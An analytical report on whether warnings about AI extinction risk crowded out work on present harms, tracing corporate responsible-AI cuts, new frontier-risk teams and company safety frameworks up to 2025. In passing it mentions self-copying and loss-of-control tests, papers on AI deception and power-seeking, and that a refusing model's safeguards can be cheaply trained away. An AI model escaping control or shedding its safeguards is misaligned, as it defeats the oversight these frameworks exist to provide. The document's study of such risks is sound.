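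The search analysis estimated how interest in existential risk affected interest in other topics, allowing for the general rise in interest in AI. Most of the effects were too small to distinguish from zero. Interest in existential risk was associated with more searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, and fewer searches for copyright. Both effects were about 0.3 standard deviations, roughly the difference between an average week and one with more searches than 62% of weeks. The copyright result deserves some notice because copyright infringement is one of the present harms that companies might want lawmakers to forget. But people search for "copyright" for many reasons unrelated to AI, as the writer acknowledged.

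Critics of the industry seemed to gain followers faster during and after the surge. Grants grew too. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year as its 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. On 1 November, ten American foundations pledged more than $200 million to work on present harms. The comparison with environmentalism was less helpful, because the writer could not determine whether concern about climate change had drawn attention away from air pollution.

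The writer concluded that talk of existential risk had probably not reduced attention to present harms so far, but called each strand of evidence weak. The evidence does seem weak. ChatGPT was raising interest in almost everything to do with AI, so work on present harms could have grown, but by less than it would have without the alarm about extinction. The search model was meant to allow for this, but it assumed that nothing else influenced both kinds of interest, which the writer admitted was untrue. The grants came from foundations that already cared about present harms, so they are little guide to what governments or companies would pay for.

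### What lawmakers spent their time on

The policies of 2023 are some evidence that talk of catastrophe did not crowd out present harms. Biden's executive order addressed present harms, and Buolamwini herself called it "quite comprehensive". Between June and November, members of Congress introduced bipartisan bills on deepfakes, workers' rights, privacy and election interference. But introducing a bill takes little effort, so these bills are a poor guide to how Congress used its limited time.

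The Bletchley summit supports the critics better. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The British organisers had said in advance that other international and national bodies were better placed to handle present harms. AlgorithmWatch objected in *AI Safety Summit* that the government had backed a story wealthy interests were already promoting, instead of countering it. Catastrophe did take up most of a limited programme. But the government organised the summit around these risks, and without them there might have been no summit at which to discuss discrimination.

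American states had enacted one law related to AI in 2016 and more than 131 by 2024, according to *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026). *Regulating AI* also reviewed the reports of all 18 state AI committees that had published one. The reports emphasized AI's benefits over its risks, and their discussion of risks tended to be brief and vague. If anything crowded out present harms in these reports, enthusiasm for AI is at least as likely a cause as fear of it. Most examples of agenda-setting in Wei and colleagues' interviews did not involve catastrophe either.

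### The distraction argument, premise by premise

Critics have mostly made the argument in interviews and opinion pieces. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, wrote it out as a formal argument to see whether it holds. In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- It lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they call for self-regulation.
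- It leads companies to frame public discussion around future risks.
- It leads politicians to focus their bills on future AI.

According to this argument, talk of existential risk distracts from the harms AI causes today if it has these effects. For each effect, the philosophers asked whether it was real, whether such talk had caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

They thought the evidence of causation was especially weak. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Executives dominate the debate over AI, but they also dominated debates over tobacco and energy, where they usually played the risks down. Kayser-Bril draws the opposite conclusion from the same contrast, that AI executives discovered a new trick, and the contrast alone doesn't show which conclusion is right.

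The philosophers are less convincing on whether companies steer the debate toward future risks. They found limited evidence of this, and pointed out that in February 2024 Google's chief executive called biased and historically inaccurate pictures from Gemini "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. But a company can respond to a scandal over its product and still direct lawmakers toward future risks, as Amodei had openly done in his Senate testimony.

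Their evidence about politicians is also mixed. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems but vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic harms. The deepfake laws are good evidence that lawmakers could deal with present harms while they argued about future ones. The veto is harder to interpret, because a company using catastrophe as a diversion would want a long debate that produced no law.

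Swoboda and colleagues also rejected the assumption that the total amount of attention is fixed, since concern about very large risks can lead people to examine smaller ones. They conceded that some distraction could occur. For example, someone who wants to reduce present harms might prioritize removing biased text from training data, while someone planning for existential risk might consider that ineffective. Overall, they judged the argument "largely unsupported".

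Their main empirical evidence for that judgement was the Effective Altruism Forum analysis, so the two should not count as independent findings. Risto Uuk, one of the philosophers, also works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the March 2023 call for a pause. They examined only the effects of talk of catastrophe. A company could try to distract lawmakers and fail, so evidence of little distraction would not show that no company had tried.

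### Two groups of researchers

If talk of catastrophe drew talent away from present harms, the effect might appear in research. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* sorted 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 by keyword into safety, ethics or a mixture, then mapped who had written papers with whom. By its measure, 83% of collaborations stayed within one group. Only 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher could be linked through five or fewer steps of co-authorship, compared with 21.5% when the labels were assigned at random.

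The separation is real, but some of the study's figures exaggerate it. The best-connected 5% of authors lay on 88% of the shortest paths between the two groups. When the labels were shuffled at random, the figure was still 86%, so most of that concentration comes from a few very prolific authors. Among researchers with at least two papers, 51% had work matching keywords from both fields.

These findings don't show whether safety research displaced ethics research, since two groups can work separately without taking anything from each other. The researchers said they were not trying to settle the distraction argument. The number of papers in their collection rose from 510 in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024, so the groups were not dividing a fixed number of papers. A test of displacement would have to estimate whether ethics research grew more slowly than it would have if safety research had not expanded.

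*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), a second survey of the literature, covered 3,550 papers. It found that ethics papers were distinctly concerned with injustice and safety papers with catastrophic risk, while both shared concerns such as transparency and weak governance. Over time, the safety papers became more similar to the typical ethics paper. One would not expect this if safety were pulling ethics researchers toward its own subjects, though Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may be making all papers sound alike. They describe the divide as a struggle over scarce attention and funding, but they did not measure either.

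### Which claims have been tested

Of the three claims, only the one about the public has been tested directly, and the results mostly went against it. The evidence on lawmakers is circumstantial. Nobody has counted hearing hours or staff time before and after the spring of 2023, or compared legislatures that heard many warnings of catastrophe with similar ones that heard few. Catastrophe took up most of the agenda at Bletchley, but the state laws and the executive order still addressed present harms.

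None of these studies tests the claim about companies' own resources. Scarcity is most plausible inside companies, because a single employer pays for both kinds of safety work and decides how many people to hire for each.

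## 2022 to 2024: cuts to responsible-AI teams and growth of frontier-risk teams

Between 2022 and 2024, several technology companies closed or broke up responsible-AI teams, which worked mainly on fairness, bias, privacy and other present harms. In the same years, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set up frontier-risk teams, which work mainly on catastrophic misuse and loss of control of AI. Critics who think talk of catastrophe drew resources away from present harms can cite both trends, but Google is the only company that both cut responsible-AI teams and set up frontier-risk teams, and OpenAI also closed two of its own frontier-risk teams in this period.

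| Date | Company and team | What the company did | People | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Meta, Responsible Innovation | Closed it | About 24 | Still committed to the team's aims |
| October 2022 | Microsoft, Ethics and Society | Cut it | From about 30 (in 2020) to about 7 | Move the work into product teams |
| November 2022 | Twitter, machine-learning ethics | Cut it | From 18 to 1 | Heavy daily losses |
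| March 2023 | Microsoft, Ethics and Society | Closed it | About 7 | Move the work into product teams |
| July 2023 | OpenAI, Superalignment | Created it | – | Learn to control AI much smarter than people |
| October 2023 | OpenAI, Preparedness | Created it | – | Track catastrophic risks, including CBRN and cyber |
| November 2023 | Meta, Responsible AI | Split it up | – | Put more resources into generative AI |
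| Early 2024 | Google, Responsible Innovation | Moved 90% of it to trust and safety | – | Bring the work to the centre of trust and safety |
| February 2024 | Google DeepMind, AI Safety and Alignment | Created it from old and new teams | – | Make current and future models safe |
| April 2024 | Google Research, Responsible AI | Moved it into Google DeepMind | – | Be closer to where Google builds models |
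| May 2024 | OpenAI, Superalignment | Dissolved it | – | Spread the work across research |
| October 2024 | OpenAI, AGI Readiness | Dissolved it | – | Move staff to other teams |

### Why companies closed their responsible-AI teams

Meta, then called Facebook, set up its Responsible Innovation team in 2018 to spot possible harms in its products. When it closed the team in 2022, it said that most members would get other roles but did not guarantee everyone a job (Fortune, 2022). In March 2023, Meta said that most of them were still at the company and worked directly with product teams (Bove, 2023, *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams*).

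Meta disbanded its separate Responsible AI team in November 2023. Verdict's *Meta disbands Responsible AI team to focus more on generative AI* (2023) reports that most members moved to the generative AI group and some to AI infrastructure. A Meta spokesman, Jon Carvill, said in IBTimes UK's *Meta Splits Up Its Responsible AI Team* that they would keep supporting responsible-AI work across the company. Weeks earlier, Meta had told the British government in its *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) that it continued to invest in the team's work on privacy and fairness. Michael Bennett, who leads responsible-AI work at Northeastern University, told TechTarget that Meta may have thought the team brought in too little revenue, or may have wanted its members closer to the engineers.

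Twitter's team that looked for bias in the company's algorithms lost 17 of its 18 members soon after Elon Musk bought the company. The Quint reported that Musk wrote there was no choice because Twitter was losing more than $4 million a day. Musk cut about half of Twitter's workforce overall, so the losses cannot fully explain why he cut 94% of this team. Bove reports that the team knew Musk intended to eliminate it and hurried to publish its research first.

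Rumman Chowdhury, who led the team, offered two explanations, neither involving catastrophic risk. She said that companies treat AI ethics as "a cost center, not a revenue center" (Nelson, 2023, *Tech Firms are Laying Off Their AI Ethicists (Sigh)*). In an interview excerpted by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2023), she also blamed people who saw ethics work as part of a "woke liberal agenda".

Microsoft's Ethics and Society team helped designers apply the company's AI principles to products. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* draws on a recording of an October 2022 meeting where John Montgomery, a vice-president, explained the first cut to the team. He said that Satya Nadella, the chief executive, and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, were pressing hard to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly. Most of the team moved elsewhere in Microsoft,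 and the company eliminated what remained on 6 March 2023.

Microsoft kept three other groups working on AI risks, and its Office of Responsible AI continued to write company-wide rules. According to Information Age's *AI ethics staff layoffs across big tech bring safety concerns*, Microsoft said that the closed team, Ethics and Society, had fewer than ten members and that hundreds of people still worked on responsible AI. If so, the final closure cut the company's responsible-AI staff by a few percent at most. Former members replied that product teams often could not tell how the central office's principles applied to their work, and that Ethics and Society had shown them. Staff numbers don't measure the loss of that guidance.

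Google's Responsible Innovation team reviewed more than 500 projects in a year, including the chatbot Bard, against the company's AI principles. Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team* reports that the team's founder, Jen Gennai, left and that Google gave few details about how the reviews would continue. In April 2024, chief executive Sundar Pichai told employees in *Building for our AI future* that trust and safety was investing more in AI testing. He also moved the Responsible AI teams from Google Research to Google DeepMind, which already housed the new safety organisation. Google therefore comes closest to swapping responsible-AI work for frontier-risk work, but Pichai's memo describes a move between departments and doesn't show whether the teams' subjects changed too.

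### The new teams, and two that did not last

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, on 5 July 2023. The team had four years to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves, and OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. On 26 October, OpenAI announced the Preparedness team, led by MIT professor Aleksander Madry. That team covered much the same four categories OpenAI later used in the GPT-4o system card.

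Google DeepMind's safety organisation, led by the Berkeley professor Anca Dragan, combined existing safety teams with new ones, including one for AGI safety. Its remit also included present harms such as bad medical advice, risks to children and the amplification of bias. In August 2024 members of its AGI safety group wrote that the group had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024, which together would nearly double its size. These are the best figures for growth in frontier-risk work, but they cover only part of the organisation.

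Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the ten-month-old Superalignment team, saying it would integrate the work more deeply into its other research. Leike wrote publicly that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In October Miles Brundage, who advised the company on whether it and the world were ready for AGI, also resigned. He said that OpenAI would divide his AGI Readiness team among other teams, and that he wanted to work on policy with more freedom to publish.

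Leike and the Microsoft employees whose team worked on present harms both said that their companies' hurry to release products had left too little room for their work. This is some evidence that both kinds of safety team were competing with products more than with each other. Leike and these employees were unhappy employees who had lost their teams, but Montgomery, who was carrying out the cut at Microsoft, gave the same explanation.

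OpenAI dissolved the two teams whose work was closest to the safety movement's oldest worry, the arrival of machines more capable than people. It kept Preparedness, which tested for weapons and cyber risks. This suggests that the concern that most distinguished the safety movement from everyone else had the least influence on which teams OpenAI kept.

### Whether people or money moved

The dates in the table suggest a transfer from responsible-AI teams to frontier-risk teams, but other causes could have produced the same dates. Technology companies laid off more than 300,000 people between the start of 2022 and March 2023, Bove reports, while Information Age puts the number of ethics staff affected in the dozens. When Meta laid off 11,000 people in November 2022, it also cut an entire 50-person team that researched machine-learning infrastructure, according to VentureBeat. A company looking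 for savings tends to cut work that earns nothing in the next quarter, so companies could have cut responsible-AI teams even without the debate over extinction.

Several of the companies that cut responsible-AI teams, including Twitter and the Amazon-owned streaming site Twitch, had no frontier-risk team to move the money to. Bloomberg Law's *Twitch Cuts in Safety, AI Ethics Raise Concerns Among Ex-Workers* (2023) reports that Twitch closed its AI ethics team in March 2023 and also cut about 15% of the staff who monitored abuse. The money Musk saved by cutting Chowdhury's team at Twitter could not pay for biology tests at OpenAI, a separate company. A researcher could have left one company for the other, but that would show a change in who was hiring rather than one employer choosing between two kinds of harm.

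Team names are a poor guide to what people worked on. Someone from Meta's Responsible AI team might have spent 2024 testing Llama for racist answers, testing it for help with chemical weapons, or making it faster, all within the generative AI group. The growing teams also did mixed work. In March 2023, OpenAI said it was expanding its policy research, alignment, and trust and safety teams, and trust and safety teams typically handle harassment and fraud as well as more extreme abuse.

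Evidence of a transfer would have to come from inside a single company. The most direct would be a list of its safety employees for each year from 2021 to 2024, with the share of time each spent on present and on catastrophic harms, which would show whether the same people changed subjects. Researchers would also need budgets. Suppose a company went from 60 people on present harms and 20 on catastrophic ones to 40 on each. If its safety budget stayed the same and managers approved both changes together, that would be good evidence of a transfer. The evidence would be much weaker if the company cut the 20 jobs in a general layoff and paid for the 20 new ones from a later investment. Researchers should also compare the cuts with those in other research teams that bring in no revenue, to separate a decision about ethics from one about costs.

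Outsiders could collect some of this staffing data from career histories and job advertisements. Recruiting News Network, citing the job site Indeed, reported that advertisements with "trust and safety" in the title fell 70% between January 2022 and early 2023 among employers in all sectors. A matching count of advertisements for biosecurity and AI evaluation jobs, broken down by company, would at least show whether one kind of hiring replaced the other.

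### What the companies published

Published research is another place to look for the change. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, produced by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. It classes 1,178 of them as work on safety and reliability, and uses a language model to sort these into eight topics by title and abstract.

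Company research increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing, while attention to bias waned. Strauss and colleagues even say that only academic researchers now pay attention to ethics and bias. They also searched all the generative AI papers for keywords linked to high-risk uses, such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. After they divided credit for each paper among its authors, 4% of company papers matched, against 6% of university papers. There were 8 company papers and 53 university papers on misinformation, and 2 company papers and 3 university papers on copyright.

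The gap between 4% and 6% is small, and universities had no product to protect, so the neglect of these subjects was mostly field-wide, although companies did worse on some of them. The keywords also leave out bias itself, so the 4% figure does not measure the decline that Strauss and colleagues describe.

The eight topics also don't separate present harms from catastrophic ones. Alignment includes both teaching a chatbot to be polite and helpful and studying whether a model might deceive its makers. Testing includes ordinary performance benchmarks. A company could therefore write more about both topics without writing about pathogens.

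Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, looked only at research relevant to large-scale misuse or accidents. They found 80 such papers from Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024:

| Subject | Papers |
|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 |
| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | 19 |
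| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Power-seeking and honesty | 6 |
| Safety by design, removing dangerous knowledge, demonstrations of misalignment | 5 |

Only 9 of the 80 papers (11%) were about tests for dangerous capabilities, the work closest to the turn toward catastrophic hazards. The largest group, 31 papers, was about human feedback. Researchers first developed this method to keep AI under human control, but it also stops chatbots from insulting people and makes them more useful to customers, so the count depends heavily on how these papers are classified. Classifying them as work on present harms would cut the catastrophic share of this collection from 100% to 61%.

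Paper counts can also misrepresent how much work companies do. Delaney and colleagues note that companies may keep safety research private to avoid helping attackers or competitors, and this applies especially to weapons tests. A fairness researcher whom Meta moves to a product team may do the same work but stop publishing it. Strauss and colleagues also saw signs that several institutions published less between 2023 and 2024, with the steepest drop at Google DeepMind. The finding about bias from Strauss and colleagues fits the decline in bias reporting that Reuel and colleagues found in companies' release reports. Together, these findings are fairly good evidence that companies told the public less about bias, and weaker evidence that they worked on it less.

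Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and "x-risk" ideology, the safety movement's concern with extinction. They say alignment and evaluation research grew out of that ideology, but they did not test either cause. Delaney and colleagues left the companies' values out of their analysis of incentives because they could not tell how a wish to reduce large-scale risks would affect the choice of research topics.

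### How the accounts fit the record

Frontier-risk teams grew where people from the safety movement worked, as the safety-influence account predicts. Leike and Brundage had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre that Open Philanthropy helped fund, and DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg shared the movement's fears. Meta, Microsoft and Twitter had fewer such people and announced no comparable teams. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind were also building some of the strongest models, so the capability account predicts the same pattern. OpenAI's Preparedness team, like the companies' first weapons tests, began before controlled studies had measured uplift.

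OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power was its most expensive commitment to its safety staff, so it would have been strong evidence of conviction if the company had clearly kept it. Leike's complaint about computing power is evidence that it did not. The team ended when he and Sutskever left, which suggests that it had depended on them. That dependence is what one would expect if the safety-influence account is right, but it also means that their influence was fragile.

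The dates of the cuts fit poorly with the diversion version of the regulatory-strategy account, which predicts that work on present harms will shrink as a company's warnings of catastrophe grow. Meta closed its first team, Microsoft cut Ethics and Society from about 30 people to seven, and Musk dismissed Chowdhury's team before OpenAI released ChatGPT and months before executives warned the Senate about AI. Even earlier, in December 2020, Google parted with Timnit Gebru, who helped lead its ethical-AI team, after a dispute over a paper critical of large language models. Meta closed two teams, and its executives were the most open in dismissing fears of extinction.

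The diversion explanation fits two executives better. Musk eliminated Twitter's ethics team in November 2022 and signed the call for a pause in March 2023. Montgomery cited Kevin Scott's demand for speed when he cut the Microsoft team, and Scott signed the extinction statement less than three months after the company closed the team. Their behaviour is consistent with using distant dangers as cover, but equally consistent with worrying about future AI while hurrying to sell current AI.

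Closing a responsible-AI team could reduce a company's liability more directly than talking about catastrophe, because it would leave fewer memos for a plaintiff to find. Platformer notes that teams like Microsoft's write down risks that could cause legal trouble if revealed in a lawsuit. In 2022 the Microsoft team warned in a memo that Bing Image Creator could copy living artists' styles almost perfectly, and proposed blocking their names as prompts. Employees said Microsoft did not do this, while the company said it had changed the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns. In February 2023, Getty Images sued another company, Stability AI, for training an image generator on its pictures without permission. Nobody has produced evidence that Microsoft closed its team to reduce its liability.

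## September 2023 to February 2025: which companies wrote catastrophic-risk policies first

Staff numbers and paper counts are only a rough measure of what AI companies cared about. In September 2023 the companies began to write down which dangers would make them hold back a model. These policies, known as frontier safety frameworks, set thresholds for dangerous abilities and tie each one to safeguards. Anthropic published the first, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months. Most other large American developers waited until February 2025, the deadline they had accepted at a summit in Seoul.

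### How a framework works

Anthropic (2023) modelled its *Responsible Scaling Policy* loosely on the American government's biosafety levels, which require stricter precautions for more dangerous germs. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Claude 2, Anthropic's best model at the time, was at ASL-2 because it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but was too unreliable to add much risk. A model would reach ASL-3 if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself without human help, or if access to it would substantially increase the risk of a deliberate catastrophe. Catastrophe here meant something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

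Anthropic measured how much a model would help someone make a biological weapon compared with search engines and textbooks. It left other companies' language models out of the comparison so that it could not excuse a dangerous model by pointing to a rival's. It also counted any ability that someone could bring out for less than 1% of the cost of training the model. A model that refuses to discuss pathogens can therefore still be at ASL-3, because an attacker who stole it could cheaply train it to stop refusing.

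Anthropic promised to test for these abilities every three months, and whenever a model's effective compute had grown fourfold. Effective compute is roughly the computing power that training would have needed without any improvement in technique. The tests should give a warning while a model is still about a factor of six short of the danger point. Suppose, for example, that a model becomes dangerous at 60 units of effective compute, and the tests give a warning from 10 units up. In the worst case, a model tested at just under 10 units triggers no warning, and the next test comes at just under 40, still below 60.

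A warning triggers two sets of safeguards. Before training the model further, Anthropic must secure its weights well enough that criminals and terrorists would probably fail to steal them. Before releasing the model, Anthropic must have leading experts try to get seriously useful help from it with CBRN weapons or cyberattacks, and they must fail after at least dozens of hours on each subject. Anthropic must also run software that detects attempted misuse, and keep users' prompts and the model's answers for at least 30 days.

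If the security is not ready when the warning comes, Anthropic must pause training. It can resume once it has built the security and defined the next level, ASL-4, or if it decides that the test was too cautious and writes a better one. If the model has already passed the danger point, Anthropic must lock down the weights and consider deleting them.

The weakness of this procedure is that the company judges its own results. Anthropic was still developing its biology tests in September 2023, so its threshold was defined in words, with no score that an outsider could check. It acknowledged that such tests were "fundamentally difficult" and that people disagreed about the threats. Anthropic said that the policy did not change any current use of Claude, but it expected the ASL-3 rules to become "difficult, binding constraints" within a year or two, and promised to manage its finances so that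 it could afford a pause.

### Three early policies and a deadline

OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) on 18 December 2023. Twelve days earlier, Mądry (2023) had described the company's work on catastrophic risk to senators in *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI*. The framework rated risk from low to critical in each of four categories. A model scored "high" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk if it helped an expert develop a new kind of threat, or if it gave someone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, enough help to create a known one.

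OpenAI said it would not release models whose risk stayed "high" after safeguards, or keep developing models whose risk stayed "critical". It promised tighter security for models rated "high" but, unlike Anthropic, did not promise to stop training if that security was not ready in time. OpenAI called its thresholds speculative and expected to refine them.

Google DeepMind announced Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 May 2024. Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* reported that the company would discuss it at an AI summit in Seoul the following week. The framework set two biology thresholds, one for models that help amateurs develop known biological threats and one for models that help people with doctorates develop new ones. Google already tested for chemical, radiological and nuclear risks but set no thresholds for them. If safeguards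 were not ready in time, Google would put the model on hold "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests. This is more flexible than Anthropic's promise to pause.

On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in France in February 2025. The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (UK and Republic of Korea governments, 2024) committed each company to set thresholds beyond which a risk was intolerable. In the extreme, a company would not develop or release a model at all if safeguards could not keep the risk below those thresholds. AWSInsider (2024) reported that Amazon was "proud to endorse" the commitments. They were voluntary and did not list which risks counted as severe.

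The table shows the hazards for which the seven largest American developers set thresholds in their first frameworks.

| Company | First version | CBRN weapons | Cyberattacks | Autonomy or AI research | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19 September 2023 | Yes, starting with biology | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI | 18 December 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 17 May 2024 | Biology only | Yes | Yes | No |
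| Meta | 3 February 2025 | Chemical and biological | Yes | No | No |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI | 10 February 2025 (draft) | Example figures, for biology | Example figures | Example figures | No |

Not every company met the deadline. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with such policies in March 2025, ten of them among the original 16. The other six included Mistral, the French company that had sought an exemption from the AI Act, and China's Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and Samsung had published a policy for AI that runs on its devices.

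The draft from xAI (2025) narrowly met the deadline and had little content. It applied only to models "not currently in development", and its thresholds were placeholders. For a test of practical virology, the placeholder was "X% (e.g. 15%)". Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on that test, and the best language models scored 35.4%. A future version of Grok, xAI's model, would have to score below the threshold, so its score would measure how well safeguards suppressed knowledge that models already had. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* noted that the promised update took six months instead of three and dropped thresholds that the draft had included.

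### Harms without a threshold

None of the seven companies set a threshold for bias, defamation, privacy or copyright infringement. Anthropic said it dealt with bias, toxicity and privacy in other work, and Google and Meta described their frameworks as one part of a wider programme. Under these policies, a model that crosses a weapons threshold should not reach the public, but the companies made no comparable promise about a model that discriminates or falsely accuses real people of crimes.

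The nearest exception was OpenAI's persuasion category, which covered scams and attempts to sway elections, and OpenAI later moved it out of the framework.

Meta (2025) gave the most explicit reasons for its choice. A risk had to meet four criteria:

1. There must be a plausible path to the outcome, which Meta could simulate.
2. The harm must be large, devastating and potentially irreversible.
3. The harm must be new, in the sense that nobody can cause it at that scale or cost with existing tools.
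4. The harm must be immediate, or inevitable once it has begun.

Discrimination fails at least the third and fourth criteria, because people discriminated in hiring and lending long before language models and the damage builds up gradually. Defamation fails for similar reasons. Anthropic's definition of catastrophe has much the same effect, since it covers only destruction that a model causes directly, not broader social processes in which AI plays a part. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes six of the seven companies, likewise argues in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) that frameworks are most useful where a model adds to the danger from existing tools and the harm to public safety could be severe.

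These limits are defensible. Discrimination and defamation are already illegal in many countries, while no law in 2023 limited how much virology a model could know. A ban on release also makes most sense for irreversible harm. But the limits also suited the companies, which made their firmest promises about harms their models had not yet caused and vaguer ones about harms for which people were already suing. This somewhat supports the diversion version of the regulatory-strategy account, though the companies would probably have drawn the same line if they had considered only severity.

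### What the order of adoption shows

The three early adopters had the closest ties to the safety movement, and their frameworks all drew on ARC Evals, the team at the Alignment Research Center that had tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself. Anthropic wrote its policy in the spirit of a framework that Paul Christiano and ARC Evals were developing, and thanked ARC Evals for "substantial advice and collaboration". OpenAI's framework linked to ARC Evals' essay on responsible scaling, and Google thanked the group under its new name, METR. This is direct evidence that a small non-profit from the safety movement helped to shape the first three company policies.

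ARC Evals influenced the form of the policies more than which weapons they listed. It specialised in testing whether models could survive and spread without human help, and Anthropic consulted it on the threshold for that ability. Anthropic consulted biosecurity experts on biological weapons, as it had in its earlier testing.

Governments were involved from the start too. Anthropic said it had also drawn on policy proposals in Britain, the European Union and the United States, and Google cited a British government paper on safety practices. Both the early and the later frameworks reflected a mix of company choice and government influence, although only the later companies had a deadline.

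Under the capability account, the companies with the strongest models should have gone first. In September 2023 OpenAI had the strongest model, GPT-4, and it had begun testing whether its models could help with weapons before Anthropic did, but Anthropic published first and made the stricter promise. The order is weak evidence, because the gap was only three months and OpenAI had announced its Preparedness team in October. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to be first, since it presented itself to customers as the careful company. The longer gap before Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published fits both accounts, because those companies had fewer ties to the safety movement and their own models were generally weaker.

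xAI is a problem for a simple version of the safety-influence account. Musk had warned about AI for years and signed the March 2023 call for a pause. Yet his company published one of the last and weakest of these policies, which suggests that a founder's fear of extinction is not enough. Anthropic also had staff who shared the concern and advisers who had already worked out what such a policy might contain.

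Meta's case is more informative because its executives had been the most open in dismissing fears of extinction. Meta still promised to withhold any model that gave significant help with a chemical, biological or cyber catastrophe, and to stop developing any model that would "uniquely enable" such an attack. It tied the policy to the promise it had made in Seoul. The policy cannot have been a response to measured danger, since Meta wrote that its models could not yet cause any of the outcomes on its list.

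A company can evidently adopt weapons thresholds without believing that AI could cause human extinction. A government's request was enough for Meta to include weapons and cyberattacks in its policy. Meta set no thresholds for models that act on their own or improve themselves, the risks that ARC Evals had studied, and said that it preferred not to spread its efforts across "theoretical risks" that its technology might never pose. It added loss of control, the safety movement's older worry, only in a later version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*.

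Meta's framework also helped it defend releasing model weights, a practice that SB 1047 and some policy writers had put in doubt. The framework classed Meta's existing models as safe to release, argued at length that releasing weights makes AI safer, and said that Meta intended to continue. Its test was easier to pass than Anthropic's in one respect, because it compared Meta's models with "existing tools and resources" and did not rule out counting rivals' models among them. The threshold could therefore rise as the industry's models improved.

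### Templates for law

Critics can also read the frameworks as drafts of the regulation that companies wanted, and there is some evidence for this. OpenAI encouraged the rest of the industry to adopt similar approaches. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a reply to the British government, Anthropic said it would like all frontier developers to adopt such policies. In its revised *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), it wrote that risk governance should be "proportional, iterative, and exportable".

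Lawmakers copied the approach. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining their thresholds and safeguards for catastrophic risk. The law's definition of such a risk covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and models that escape their developer's control. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar.

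Under the European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers of the most capable models are expected to write a "Safety and Security Framework". These frameworks overlap so closely with company policies that METR (2025) could write a sample framework mainly from the code and fill it out from its survey of what companies had already published.

Lawmakers' copying of company policies is weak evidence of the companies' intent, because lawmakers often start from existing practice, which they can see companies are able to follow. Anthropic's wish for imitators doesn't settle the question either. A company that sincerely expects to pause its training one day has good reason to want its rivals bound by the same rule, but a company that wants to burden its rivals would also say it wants imitators.

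The content of the frameworks is better evidence. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every company below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and found that most used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for important actions. Companies trying to keep out newcomers would probably have written demanding, measurable requirements that only a rich company could meet. Magic, a start-up that makes AI for programmers, managed to publish a framework before Meta did.

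The vague thresholds in these policies fit a company that wants weak rules better than one that wants barriers to competitors, because a law that makes each developer follow its own framework lets the developer choose the thresholds. But much of the vagueness predates these laws, and in 2023 an honest engineer could not have said exactly how much virology ability would make a model too dangerous.

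European officials went beyond the companies' list of risks. Their code names harmful manipulation as a fourth main risk, alongside CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, although OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its framework a few months earlier. The officials also told developers to consider risks to fundamental rights, for which no company had set a threshold. If the companies meant their frameworks to set the limits of regulation, they succeeded more in California than in the EU.

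## 2024 to 2026: which liability rules the companies backed and fought

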